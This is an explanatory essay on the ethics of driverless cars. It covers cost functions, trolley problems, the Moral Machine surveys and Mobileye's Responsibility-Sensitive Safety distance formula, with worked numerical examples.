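# Driverless car ethics: programmable rules, or an assemblage of people, institutions and infrastructure

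## What the dispute is about and how a driverless car decides

A driverless car has an automated system that does all the driving, at least within set limits of place, weather and speed. Like any car, it can hurt people, and philosophers, engineers, lawyers and social scientists disagree about what makes its driving morally good or bad. Maya Indira Ganesh, then a doctoral candidate at Leuphana University in Germany, addressed this disagreement in a March 2017 essay on The Society Pages, a social science website. She asked whether people should think of the ethics of driverless cars as "a set of programmable rules for appropriate action" or as a process in which people, institutions, regulatory standards, infrastructure, code and engineering interact.

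Supporters of the rules view hold that engineers can and should specify a car's moral behaviour in its software, as rules, constraints or weighted values. Many of them work in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into machines. Ganesh leaned towards the assemblage view, which holds that people, institutions, codes, infrastructure and engineering produce the car's moral behaviour by interacting, so nobody can locate it in software alone. Supporters of the public institutions view think the main question is who may set the rules, and they assign that job to law and public bodies.

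An assemblage is a group of human and non-human elements whose joint effects depend on how they interact. The concept is linked to that of an emergent property, which arises from the interaction of a whole's parts and belongs to no single part. A traffic jam, for example, is not a property of any one car. If the moral quality of a car's driving is emergent, an inspector could not find it even by reading all of the car's code.

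### From sensors to steering

The driving software repeats a cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, then sort the recorded objects into classes such as pedestrian, cyclist, van and kerb. According to Ganesh, the software breaks an image into edges, corners and colour gradients, and a network learns from a very large number of images which combinations make up a ball, a cat or a child. Bicycles were known to be difficult when she wrote, because they lack a fixed outline and move at very different speeds.

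Classification produces a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, it may give a cyclist an 80 per cent chance of going straight on and a 20 per cent chance of turning left. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, generates candidate paths and scores each one with a formula called the cost function. A likely collision, hard braking, lost time and straying from the lane all raise the score. The planner takes the path with the lowest score, control software turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats with fresh readings. Some developers train one neural network to do most of this at once, which makes the separate stages harder to identify, though the tasks remain.

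The software does all this with incomplete knowledge. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argued that the likeliest mathematical model for such a car is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of possible states of the world and a set of actions. Because sensors have limited range, objects block the view and processing takes time, the software cannot tell for certain which state it is in. It keeps a belief instead, meaning a probability for each state, and revises the belief with every observation. A policy maps beliefs to actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

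r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (A cost is a reward with its sign reversed.) Exact solutions become unmanageable as the problem grows, so engineers approximate, and Roff pointed out that an approximation carries no guarantee of the best action.

Much of the work behind a driverless car's decisions happens outside the car. Many companies survey streets in advance and supply detailed maps of lanes, crossings and signals. They also define an operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the car is designed to work. When a car cannot resolve a situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, remote staff help, often by answering a question or suggesting a route while the car keeps steering. Developers send out new software over the air,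 so a whole fleet may drive differently from one day to the next. A recall, the formal remedy for a safety defect, may also consist of a software update, as some did in 2025 and 2026.

### A crossing half hidden by a van

In this example, a driverless taxi with one passenger is travelling at 50 km/h towards a marked pedestrian crossing. A delivery van stopped at the kerb just before the crossing blocks the view of the near pavement, and somebody may be standing behind it. The probabilities and weights that follow are invented, but the braking distances follow from ordinary physics.

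People make choices that affect who bears the risk long before the trip. The city either allowed parking right up to the crossing or banned it and did not enforce the ban. The company included this street, at this speed, in the car's operational design domain. Its hardware team decided where to mount the sensors, and a sensor on the front corner has a view past the van sooner than one behind the windscreen. Extra sensors cost the company or its passengers money, while using fewer leaves more of the risk with pedestrians.

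As the taxi approaches, a camera records a patch of red at the van's edge. It could be a sleeve or a tail-light, and the classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 30 per cent. Engineers had to choose the probability at which the software treats such a patch as a person. A low threshold makes the car brake for bags and shadows, exposing the passenger and the drivers behind to jolts and some risk of a rear-end collision, while a high threshold shifts the danger to pedestrians. The people who gathered the training images also influenced how the car classifies what it sees, because a classifier recognises a child in a wheelchair less reliably if it learned from few pictures of one.

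Suppose the patch is a tail-light. Prediction now has to deal with a person who may not exist. If the software tracks only the objects it has detected, the space behind the van counts as empty. If engineers want it to allow for hidden pedestrians, they have to supply a starting probability, say 10 per cent. The sensors find no feet under the van, but they would miss feet 40 per cent of the time. The revised probability that somebody is there is

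(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent. The starting figure was somebody's choice too. An average for the whole city would be much too low outside a school at half past three.

The planner then compares staying at 50 km/h with slowing to 30. If the taxi starts braking half a second after detecting a hazard, and brakes firmly at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 10 metres from 30. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the taxi can stop in time from 30 km/h, but from 50 it hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. Driving the last 40 metres at the lower speed adds roughly two seconds to the passenger's trip.

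The cost function puts danger and delay on one scale. Let each second of delay cost 1, and let W be the cost of hitting a pedestrian. If there is a 4 per cent chance that somebody is there, and a 1 in 40 chance that this person steps out at the wrong moment, the chance of a collision at 50 km/h is 1 in 1,000. Keeping speed therefore costs W/1,000, while slowing costs 2, assuming the slowed car is safe. The planner slows only if W is greater than 2,000. An engineer who had set W at 1,500, perhaps after passengers complained of hesitant driving, would have made a collision equivalent to 25 minutes of a passenger's time, quite possibly without thinking of it that way. The engineer could instead impose a hard limit, so that the car never drives too fast to stop within the distance that is visibly clear. W would then no longer affect this decision, but passengers would lose time on every street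 lined with vans.

Even the control stage depends on such decisions. Worn tyres on a wet road may not let the car brake at 6 metres per second squared, and a maintenance manager decides how often somebody checks them. If the taxi stops and cannot see clearly past the van, it may request remote assistance, and how quickly staff reply depends on how many cars each of them looks after. If the taxi passes half a metre from a pedestrian, somebody at the company decides whether that was a defect and whether the fleet keeps running the old software until a fix is ready.

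### Ethical agents and trolleys

People in machine ethics still use the philosopher James Moor's 2006 classification of ethical agents to discuss whether a car that slows beside the van is acting ethically or only safely. Moor (2007) restated it a year later in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishing at least four kinds of agent. Ethical impact agents are those whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, typically about safety or security, built into their design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and limits the day's withdrawals. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a resolution when principles conflict. Moor wrote that they act from ethics,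 not merely according to it. Full ethical agents also have the consciousness, intentionality and free will that people usually attribute to normal adult humans.

A machine can be more than one kind of ethical agent. Every driverless car is an ethical impact agent, and it is also an implicit ethical agent if a designer programmed it always to slow to 30 km/h beside an obstructed crossing. An explicit ethical agent would need to represent the pedestrian's claim to safety and the passenger's claim to a quick journey, and would adjust the balance between them to the school, the time of day and the rain. A planner with a weight like W is hard to classify. W sets how much a pedestrian's injury counts against delay on every street the car enters, but it is only a number, and nothing in the software marks it as moral. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes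 be a matter of degree, and this looks like such a case.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents. He thought the most serious objection was that computers lack the common-sense knowledge on which ethics often depends. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 version for general readers, he cited autonomous cars that could already handle city streets as a sign that robots were improving in open surroundings. Ganesh used Moor's term for what she saw as the ambition behind driverless cars, a machine that calculates the best action in a dilemma, but she resisted it as an account of ethics. Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed the value of Moor's classification for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

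The best-known dilemma in this debate is the trolley problem, a thought experiment used to test moral principles, in which every available action lets someone die. It comes from Foot's (1967) article on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which imagines the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Foot assumed people would say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man. Yet most would be appalled if a judge framed an innocent man and had him executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, though this would also trade one life for five. Foot argued that the driver faces two negative duties, not to injure five men and not to injure one, and should do the least injury he can. The judge must instead weigh a negative duty not to injure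 against a positive duty to bring aid, which is generally weaker.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a difficulty with the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die. She imagined a bystander at a switch who can save the five by an act that kills one. If he does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, so the principle requires him to leave the switch alone. Thomson's own feeling was that he may throw it. Yet a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. Thomson called the puzzle of why the bystander may act when the surgeon may not "The Trolley Problem".

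Both philosophers largely took the verdicts as given and looked for a principle to explain them. Writers on driverless cars instead imagine that the brakes fail and the car must hit one group or another, so the programmer needs a verdict in advance. The Moral Machine, an online project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put such cases to the public. Their outcomes are usually certain. Foot remarked that outcomes hardly ever would be in real life, since the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel, but she set the uncertainty aside to test a principle. In the van example, even the presence of a person beside the van is a matter of probability. Roff thinks this difference makes the trolley problem a distraction from how the cars work. Patrick Lin, the philosopher she was answering, defended it as a way to isolate assumptions, such as whether numbers matter.

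### Three questions that run together

Suppose the taxi keeps its speed and hits someone who steps out from behind the van. One factual question for engineers and investigators is what caused the car to behave as it did. The answer may be a combination of the parked van, the sensor mounts, the 10 per cent and W.

Two investigators could agree about every cause of the crash and still disagree about what it would have meant for the car to be ethical. It might have meant that the software gave the pedestrian's safety its proper weight, that risk was distributed fairly across everyone on the street, or that people built, licensed and supervised the car responsibly.

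There is also the practical question of where to intervene so that the next taxi does better, which need not be where things went wrong. Even if W was badly chosen, a parking ban might prevent more injuries than changing W would. A software update might likewise be the quickest remedy even if the parking was the real problem.

People in this dispute often move from one of these questions to another without saying so. The claim that many people and institutions shape the car's driving is about causes. It does not show that ethics cannot take the form of rules, because those people might together write good ones. An engineer can type a value for W, but that does not show that the value makes the car ethical. Moor separated cause from blame when he suggested that people could hold robots causally responsible for their actions and then repair them. Roff thought it absurd to say that the car has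 an obligation not to kill, but not at all absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. Ganesh suspected that when people talk about "ethics" in hypothetical crashes, they are often asking who is accountable, who will pay, or how to regulate machine intelligence. A supporter of the public institutions view would also ask who gave the engineer the authority to choose W.

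## The case for giving the car explicit moral rules

The engineering argument for moral rules in driving software took shape around 2014. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Noah Goodall (2014), a transport researcher in Virginia, started from the claim that driverless cars will crash even if every part works perfectly. Even when it is driven correctly, a car can enter what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, in which every possible movement ends in a collision. Goodall gave the example of a car waiting at a red light, surrounded by queued vehicles, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

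Sometimes the car still has a choice about how to crash. In a case Goodall adapted from the writer Gary Marcus, an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which means a severe crash for it alone. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which probably ends in a severe crash for both, though the bus may still correct its course in time. To compare the options, Goodall wrote, the planner needs a cost function, which in a primitive form could be

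f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where X is a path, x is one of its possible outcomes, P(x | X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path, and s(x) is a number for how bad the outcome would be. Goodall thought the outcomes and probabilities were the hardest part technically and s the hardest part morally.

Changing s can change what the car does even when the bridge, the sensors and the probabilities stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe crash counts 10 for each vehicle in it, a moderate crash counts 4, and the bus has a 10 per cent chance of correcting. Driving off the bridge scores 10, hitting the bus scores 8 and squeezing past scores 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the car hits the bus, which has the lowest score. If an engineer raises the figure for a moderate crash from 4 to 6, hitting the bus scores 12 and the car drives off the bridge. If the engineer then counts only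 the car's own occupants, the scores become 10, 6 and 9, and the car hits the bus again.

### A ranking in every planner

Lin (2016) argued in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that any decision to strike one object rather than another depends on how much weight each is given, and that neither science nor engineering can discover what those weights ought to be. "Values are something that we humans must stipulate and ideally agree upon," he wrote. An engineer who never thinks about ethics still stipulates values. For example, if the engineer's formula leaves out harm to animals, the car gives no weight to hitting a dog.

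A rule that the car must brake in its lane and never swerve is still a ranking, because it puts the risk on whoever is directly ahead or close behind, even if the next lane is empty. Lin pointed out that on a wet road, or with a tailgater behind, hard braking may be more dangerous than steering around an obstacle.

The other half of the argument is that people can inspect and correct a written ranking. Goodall and Lin both used the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. A formula that minimises expected injury sends the car into the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Riders who protect themselves would become the preferred targets, and Lin suspected that some would ride without helmets as a result. If the formula measures harm in dollars, it also favours hitting the cheaper of two cars. People can find these faults in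 a written formula before anybody crashes, which they cannot do with a human driver's priorities. An engineer can then remove the faults, for instance by forbidding the planner to take helmets into account.

This advantage depends on who can read the ranking. Goodall noted that manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour their own passengers, since few people want a car that might protect a stranger instead of their family. A company could hide such a preference in a neural network, where it would be detectable only from long-term crash statistics. He therefore wanted the standards to be open. Even a public number can be hard to interpret, as W was in the van example.

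### Reflex and forethought

Lin thought that programming also changes how people should judge a crash. A driver who is startled by a deer, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family will probably not be prosecuted for that alone, because a split-second reaction involves no malice or forethought. Programmers can't use this excuse, because they decide in advance how the car will react.

Lin imagined a driverless car waiting at an intersection while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. The car is programmed to escape rear-end collisions whenever it can do so safely, so it turns right, sparing its passenger whiplash, and the truck drives on and kills a couple of the children. Lin wrote that people could construe this as premeditated homicide if the programmer foresaw it, or as gross negligence if the programmer didn't.

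This seems too harsh as a general verdict on programmers. A road engineer who leaves a guard rail off a quiet bend may also know roughly how many people will die as a result over several decades, and hardly anyone calls it homicide. Lin's contrast does support the narrower claim that someone with months to think and colleagues to consult has fewer excuses than someone with half a second. It is also an argument for software, because Goodall expected a computer to compare possible crashes much faster and more precisely than a frightened driver could.

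The contrast gets weaker when the car learns its behaviour from examples. In *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*, from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Lin himself reserved the word "forethought" for choices that people program in advance. The philosophers John Basl and Jeff Behrends observed in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that somebody still decides how much of the training data should concern crashes and which responses to mark as desirable. On their account, the value choices remain, but outsiders will find them harder to read in training examples than in a formula.

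### Three ways to build in morals

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2008 book *Moral Machines* distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to machine ethics. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) matched these to methods in artificial intelligence. In a top-down approach, designers choose a set of ethical rules and build the decision procedure around it. One system the paper describes ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" in a fixed order. Separate software labels each available action with the principles it would violate, and the system takes the action whose violations rank as least serious. Engineers can check such a system before anyone uses it, but they have to settle on one interpretation of each term, and "harm" on a road could mean a death, a bruise or a bad fright.

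Goodall used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to show how rules can fail when taken literally. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. A car that followed it literally might not leave the driveway, and it could not brake sharply to avoid a collision, because braking might give its passengers whiplash.

In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns right from wrong without anyone giving it an ethical theory. Goodall suggested training a neural network on recordings and simulations of crashes and near-crashes, together with scores from people who had judged each response without time pressure. ALVINN, an early project at Carnegie Mellon University, was a precedent of sorts. Its network learned to steer by watching a human driver for two minutes. But people do not always drive as they think they should, so a network trained on real behaviour could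 learn to push another car into oncoming traffic to save its own passengers. A network can also learn things nobody intended from narrow training data, and it cannot explain its decisions.

Wallach and Allen call a system hybrid if it starts with rules or values and modifies them as it learns. Goodall's proposal is a more cautious hybrid, because the rules stay fixed. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would first agree on a few widely accepted rules: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users take priority. Where the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car would brake and evade. Later, when the technology allows, a neural network would handle the cases that the rules leave open, within the limits they set. In the last phase, other software would translate the network's reasoning into ordinary language,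 so that engineers could find out why a car behaved wrongly and fix it.

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson found a way for a program to learn moral principles from cases. Their early program W.D. was named after the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties that can conflict. In the Andersons' later work, as Charisi and colleagues describe it, each training case compares two actions, one more ethical than the other. Whole numbers record how far each action involves features such as harm, benefit or respect for a person's autonomy, and are positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. The program then searches for a rule that picks the more ethical action in every case.

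For the taxi approaching the van, the features might be pedestrian safety and passenger time, each scored on an invented scale from −2 to 2. Slowing scores 1 on safety and −1 on time, while keeping speed scores −2 and 1. The judges prefer slowing, which gains 3 points of safety and loses 2 of time. At an open, empty crossing, both actions score 0 on safety, and the judges prefer keeping speed. From these two cases, a program might infer that a gain of 3 in safety justifies a loss of 2 in time, and that a car should not give up time for no gain in safety. A third case, with a gain of 1 in safety, would show whether a smaller gain is enough. Unlike a neural network, this method produces a rule that a person can read and dispute. The rule still depends on the experts who scored the cases and on the features they thought to include. Goodall discussed W.D. and its medical successor MedEthEx as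 evidence that software can solve some ethical problems, but warned that the field was at an early stage and had trouble with uncertainty.

### Cars that people praise and would not buy

If engineers have to choose a ranking in advance, they may want to know which rankings the public would accept. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. They recruited 1,928 US residents, in samples of 182 to 451, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. They excluded participants who failed an easy question about the scenario, typically about a tenth.

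In the first survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer for the most moral programming was 85. In the second survey, approval of the sacrifice averaged 23 per cent when it would save only one pedestrian, and rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

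The third survey asked people to imagine riding with a relative. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten others got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 as something to buy.

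Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma, because each person does better by opting out of an arrangement that everyone would like the others to follow. Governments often solve such problems by compulsion, as with childhood vaccination. In the fifth survey, however, average agreement with laws that would enforce the sacrifice stayed below 50 out of 100, even when an algorithm would save ten people. In the sixth, the median likelihood of considering the purchase of a driverless car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if driverless cars are safer overall, a rule that makes them save the most lives in rare emergencies could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off.

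The respondents were judging imaginary cars and had probably never ridden in a driverless one, and the researchers said that opinion might shift. The outcomes in the scenarios were also certain. A survey about buying cars applies less directly to driverless taxis, whose passengers choose a ride and rarely think about the car's programming. Still, the gap between what people approve of and what they would choose for themselves is large, and it appeared in several study designs. This gap matters to the question of whether all cars should have the same "ethics settings", which Nyholm (2018) discussed in a review of the field. These results suggest that most owners would protect themselves if they could choose the settings.

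### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers also worked on the much larger Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked them to choose between two outcomes, usually in sessions of 13 dilemmas. In the main design, each side had one to five characters, and the software varied nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, male or female, fit or less fit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, legal or illegal crossing, and whether the car stayed on course or swerved. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

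The software varied the factors independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Their measure, the average marginal component effect, is the change in the probability that people spare a group when one factor changes, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age it was 0.49 in favour of the young, which means that people choosing between a younger and an older group spared the younger about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Nearly 493,000 people also answered questions about themselves. The researchers examined six characteristics, including age, sex, income and religiosity, and none reversed any of the nine preferences.

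Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster has North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young, and for sparing people of high status, was much weaker.
- The Southern cluster has Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Its preferences for the young and for high status were stronger, as were those for women and fit people, and its preference for humans over pets was weaker.

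People in individualistic cultures were more inclined to save the greater number. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally. Those in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed the road illegally.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reuses the project's published scores, which run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. For sparing the greater number, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0. The scores are relative, so Japan's 0 does not mean that its respondents were indifferent to the number spared.

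The sample is huge but self-selected. Awad and colleagues could not guarantee that it matched any country's population, and described it as closer to internet users with an interest in technology. They were reassured that the clusters resembled known cultural groupings. This resemblance makes it less likely that the differences are noise, but it does not show that the visitors were typical of their countries. The characters' ages and fates were also certain, which the researchers admitted was technologically unrealistic.

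Critics have also complained that visitors had to choose a victim. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), an experiment on how people reason in groups with an AI teammate, addresses this by adding a third option, a rule that treats all lives equally by choosing at random. Lin had earlier considered leaving the choice to chance and found that troubling too, because the car would choose between lives without deliberation.

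A deeper objection is that a popular preference may be wrong. Moral Machine users favoured executives over homeless people, and few people would want a car to do the same. Even the strong preference for the young is contestable. Lin argued that striking an 80-year-old to spare an eight-year-old looks like the age discrimination that a leading professional code for engineers forbids, and in 2017 a German government commission rejected any distinction by age in its guidelines. Awad and colleagues agreed that public opinion should not settle policy. They added that governments that give children no special status should be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

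Some researchers have nevertheless used the answers as votes or as a standard for comparison. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters. Each country has 24 weights fitted to its residents' Moral Machine choices, and in each of 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas it votes for the outcome its weights favour. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their choices lie from the human average across the nine factors. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares two specially trained models with the same human judgements. A small distance shows that a model chooses much as the website's visitors did, but it doesn't show whether they chose well.

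### Whether the dilemmas matter

Many people in the industry think all this effort is misplaced. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026) reported that David Twohig, who had worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo, considers the trolley problem a myth for driverless cars. He said that, in theory, such a car could not get into a situation where it was unable to prevent an accident.

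An older article, the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*, gave a more careful version. For a real trolley problem, a driver must notice an imminent collision in time to consider alternatives, have only one other path, which is also deadly, and still be able to steer into it. This rarely happens. It should happen even less often to a driverless car, which is never drunk or distracted and will usually have more than two paths open. Vivid talk of such cases could frighten the public and delay a technology that might prevent some of the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States. Goodall answered nine objections in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) and called this worry about delay perhaps the strongest argument against research on car ethics.

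Goodall's example of a car waiting at a red light refutes the claim that a driverless car can always prevent an accident. It is weaker evidence against the claim that dilemmas are rare. The driver behind is going to hit something, but the waiting car may have no choice of victim, so an unavoidable crash need not be a dilemma. Bonnefon and colleagues replied that with millions of cars on the road even improbable events will happen, and that the software needs some decision rule in any case. Awad and colleagues added that nobody knows how often dilemmas occur, because drivers who die cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed them. These replies show that the cases deserve an answer, but not that engineers should spend much time on it.

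Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 that trolley cases differ too much from real crashes. As Basl and Behrends summarise it, the person at the switch knows the outcomes for certain and faces no legal or moral liability, whereas designers must account for both uncertainty and liability. Basl and Behrends disagree because a thought experiment can include a switch with only an 80 per cent chance of working, or a court that will hold the person responsible.

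They also raised an objection of their own, which seems harder to answer. Two programmers might both want to save as many lives as possible but disagree about training the car on dilemmas, because one thinks the training would make it worse at ordinary driving or even get it into more dilemmas. Suppose, with invented figures, that the training prevents 5 deaths a year in dilemmas and causes 10 elsewhere. To save the most lives, the programmers should then leave it out, even though the car may sometimes hit five people where it could have hit one. So a verdict about a trolley case does not translate directly into an instruction for a car in a similar-looking situation, because designers have to choose for the whole range of situations at once.

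Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), wanted to move the discussion to mundane situations such as approaching a crossing with limited visibility. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), argued that a car could hardly detect that it was in a dilemma, or control itself precisely enough to act on a verdict. Geoff Keeling, in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), argued that trolley cases can be relevant even if they will never happen, because simplified cases can help establish which moral considerations count, and designers need to know that for realistic cases as well. Lin compared such cases to sending spiders into space to study how weightlessness affects their webs. The fact that spiders do not live in space is no objection to the experiment. Basl and Behrends also accept trolley cases as tests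 of principles, so they could agree with this much.

The emphasis on ordinary driving supports the case for explicit rules. Goodall argued that any activity that shifts risk from one person to another involves ethics, and drivers do this when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room. The blog Ethics Alarms (2017), quoting press coverage, described a 2014 Google patent for a car that moves away from a truck in one lane and closer to a small car in the other. Google may never have used it. The manoeuvre protects the passengers, because hitting a smaller object is less dangerous to them, but it shifts some risk to the people in the small car.

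One such movement makes almost no difference to anyone's safety, but the effects add up across a fleet. Suppose, again with invented figures, that keeping 30 centimetres further from cyclists lowers the chance of hitting one from 4 to 2 in 100 million passes, and raises the chance of a collision with an oncoming car by 1 in 100 million. A fleet that passes 100 million cyclists a year would then hit about two fewer of them and have about one more collision with a car. The engineer who set the distance has traded one group's safety against another's, even though no vehicle faces a choice between two victims and nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) reviews how driving software can put more risk on some groups than on others, including through biased data and commercial incentives. Some engineers now write software that distributes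 such risks deliberately.

### How far the argument goes

None of the objections refutes the claim that driving software contains value choices. Even if dilemmas are rare, the choices about lane position and speed remain. The planner can handle uncertain outcomes by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, as Goodall's formula already did. A company that refuses to discuss these choices still makes them, for example when it sets how much distance its car keeps from cyclists.

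Neither Goodall nor Lin proved that good choices in the software are enough to make the car behave well. The severity function s only scores the outcomes that the rest of the system supplies. If the classifier has mistaken a pedestrian for a tail-light, hitting her may never be among those outcomes, however much weight an engineer has given to her life. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that a ranking that saves the most lives in each crash could still lead to more deaths overall if people refuse to buy the cars. Goodall's own plan also requires people from several professions to agree on the rules, manufacturers to publish them, and somebody to check that no company has quietly favoured its own customers.

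## How moral and safety rules are written into driving software

Since Goodall and Lin made their case, engineers have put moral and safety rules into driving software as distance formulas, ranked lists, terms in a cost function and signals for training neural networks. The mathematics is often exact, but each method needs numbers or priorities that somebody has to choose. Engineers have tried some methods on public roads and others only in simulation.

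### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) partly because its researchers thought road testing could never show that a driverless car was safe enough. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the human fatality rate at about one per million hours of driving and assumes that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that level of safety with cars averaging 30 miles an hour, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed a line of the planning code. The researchers wanted instead to prove that the planner always takes reasonable care, which is what the law of negligence requires of people.

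RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Wait for others to give you the right of way, even if it is yours.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The rule about the vehicle ahead becomes a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. In the worst case that the formula covers, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car speeds up for a moment before its software responds, and then brakes fairly gently. To stop in time, it needs a gap of at least

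d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car then applies
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car might apply.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

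Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared during that time, and the front car may brake at up to 8. If the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

If it brakes at 6, its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the gap to about 24 metres.

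The formula is exact, but someone still has to choose b_min. The lower value lets the car brake gently, but it requires a 43-metre gap that other drivers will keep moving into in busy traffic. A higher value shortens the gap, so the car fits in better, provided it can brake that hard. If its engineers assumed 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4 m/s², in the worst case the car hits the stopped car ahead at about 45 km/h.

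Choosing b_max is harder, because the rear car cannot measure the brakes of the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that an infinite value would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which in the example would increase the gap from 43 to 68 metres. They argued that regulation should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness, which developers can adjust to local expectations. RSS also separates assertive from aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls this distinction fundamentally social because it depends on what a given society accepts.

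The engineering body IEEE set up a working group on such models and published the standard IEEE 2846 in 2022. The standard lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but does not set their values.

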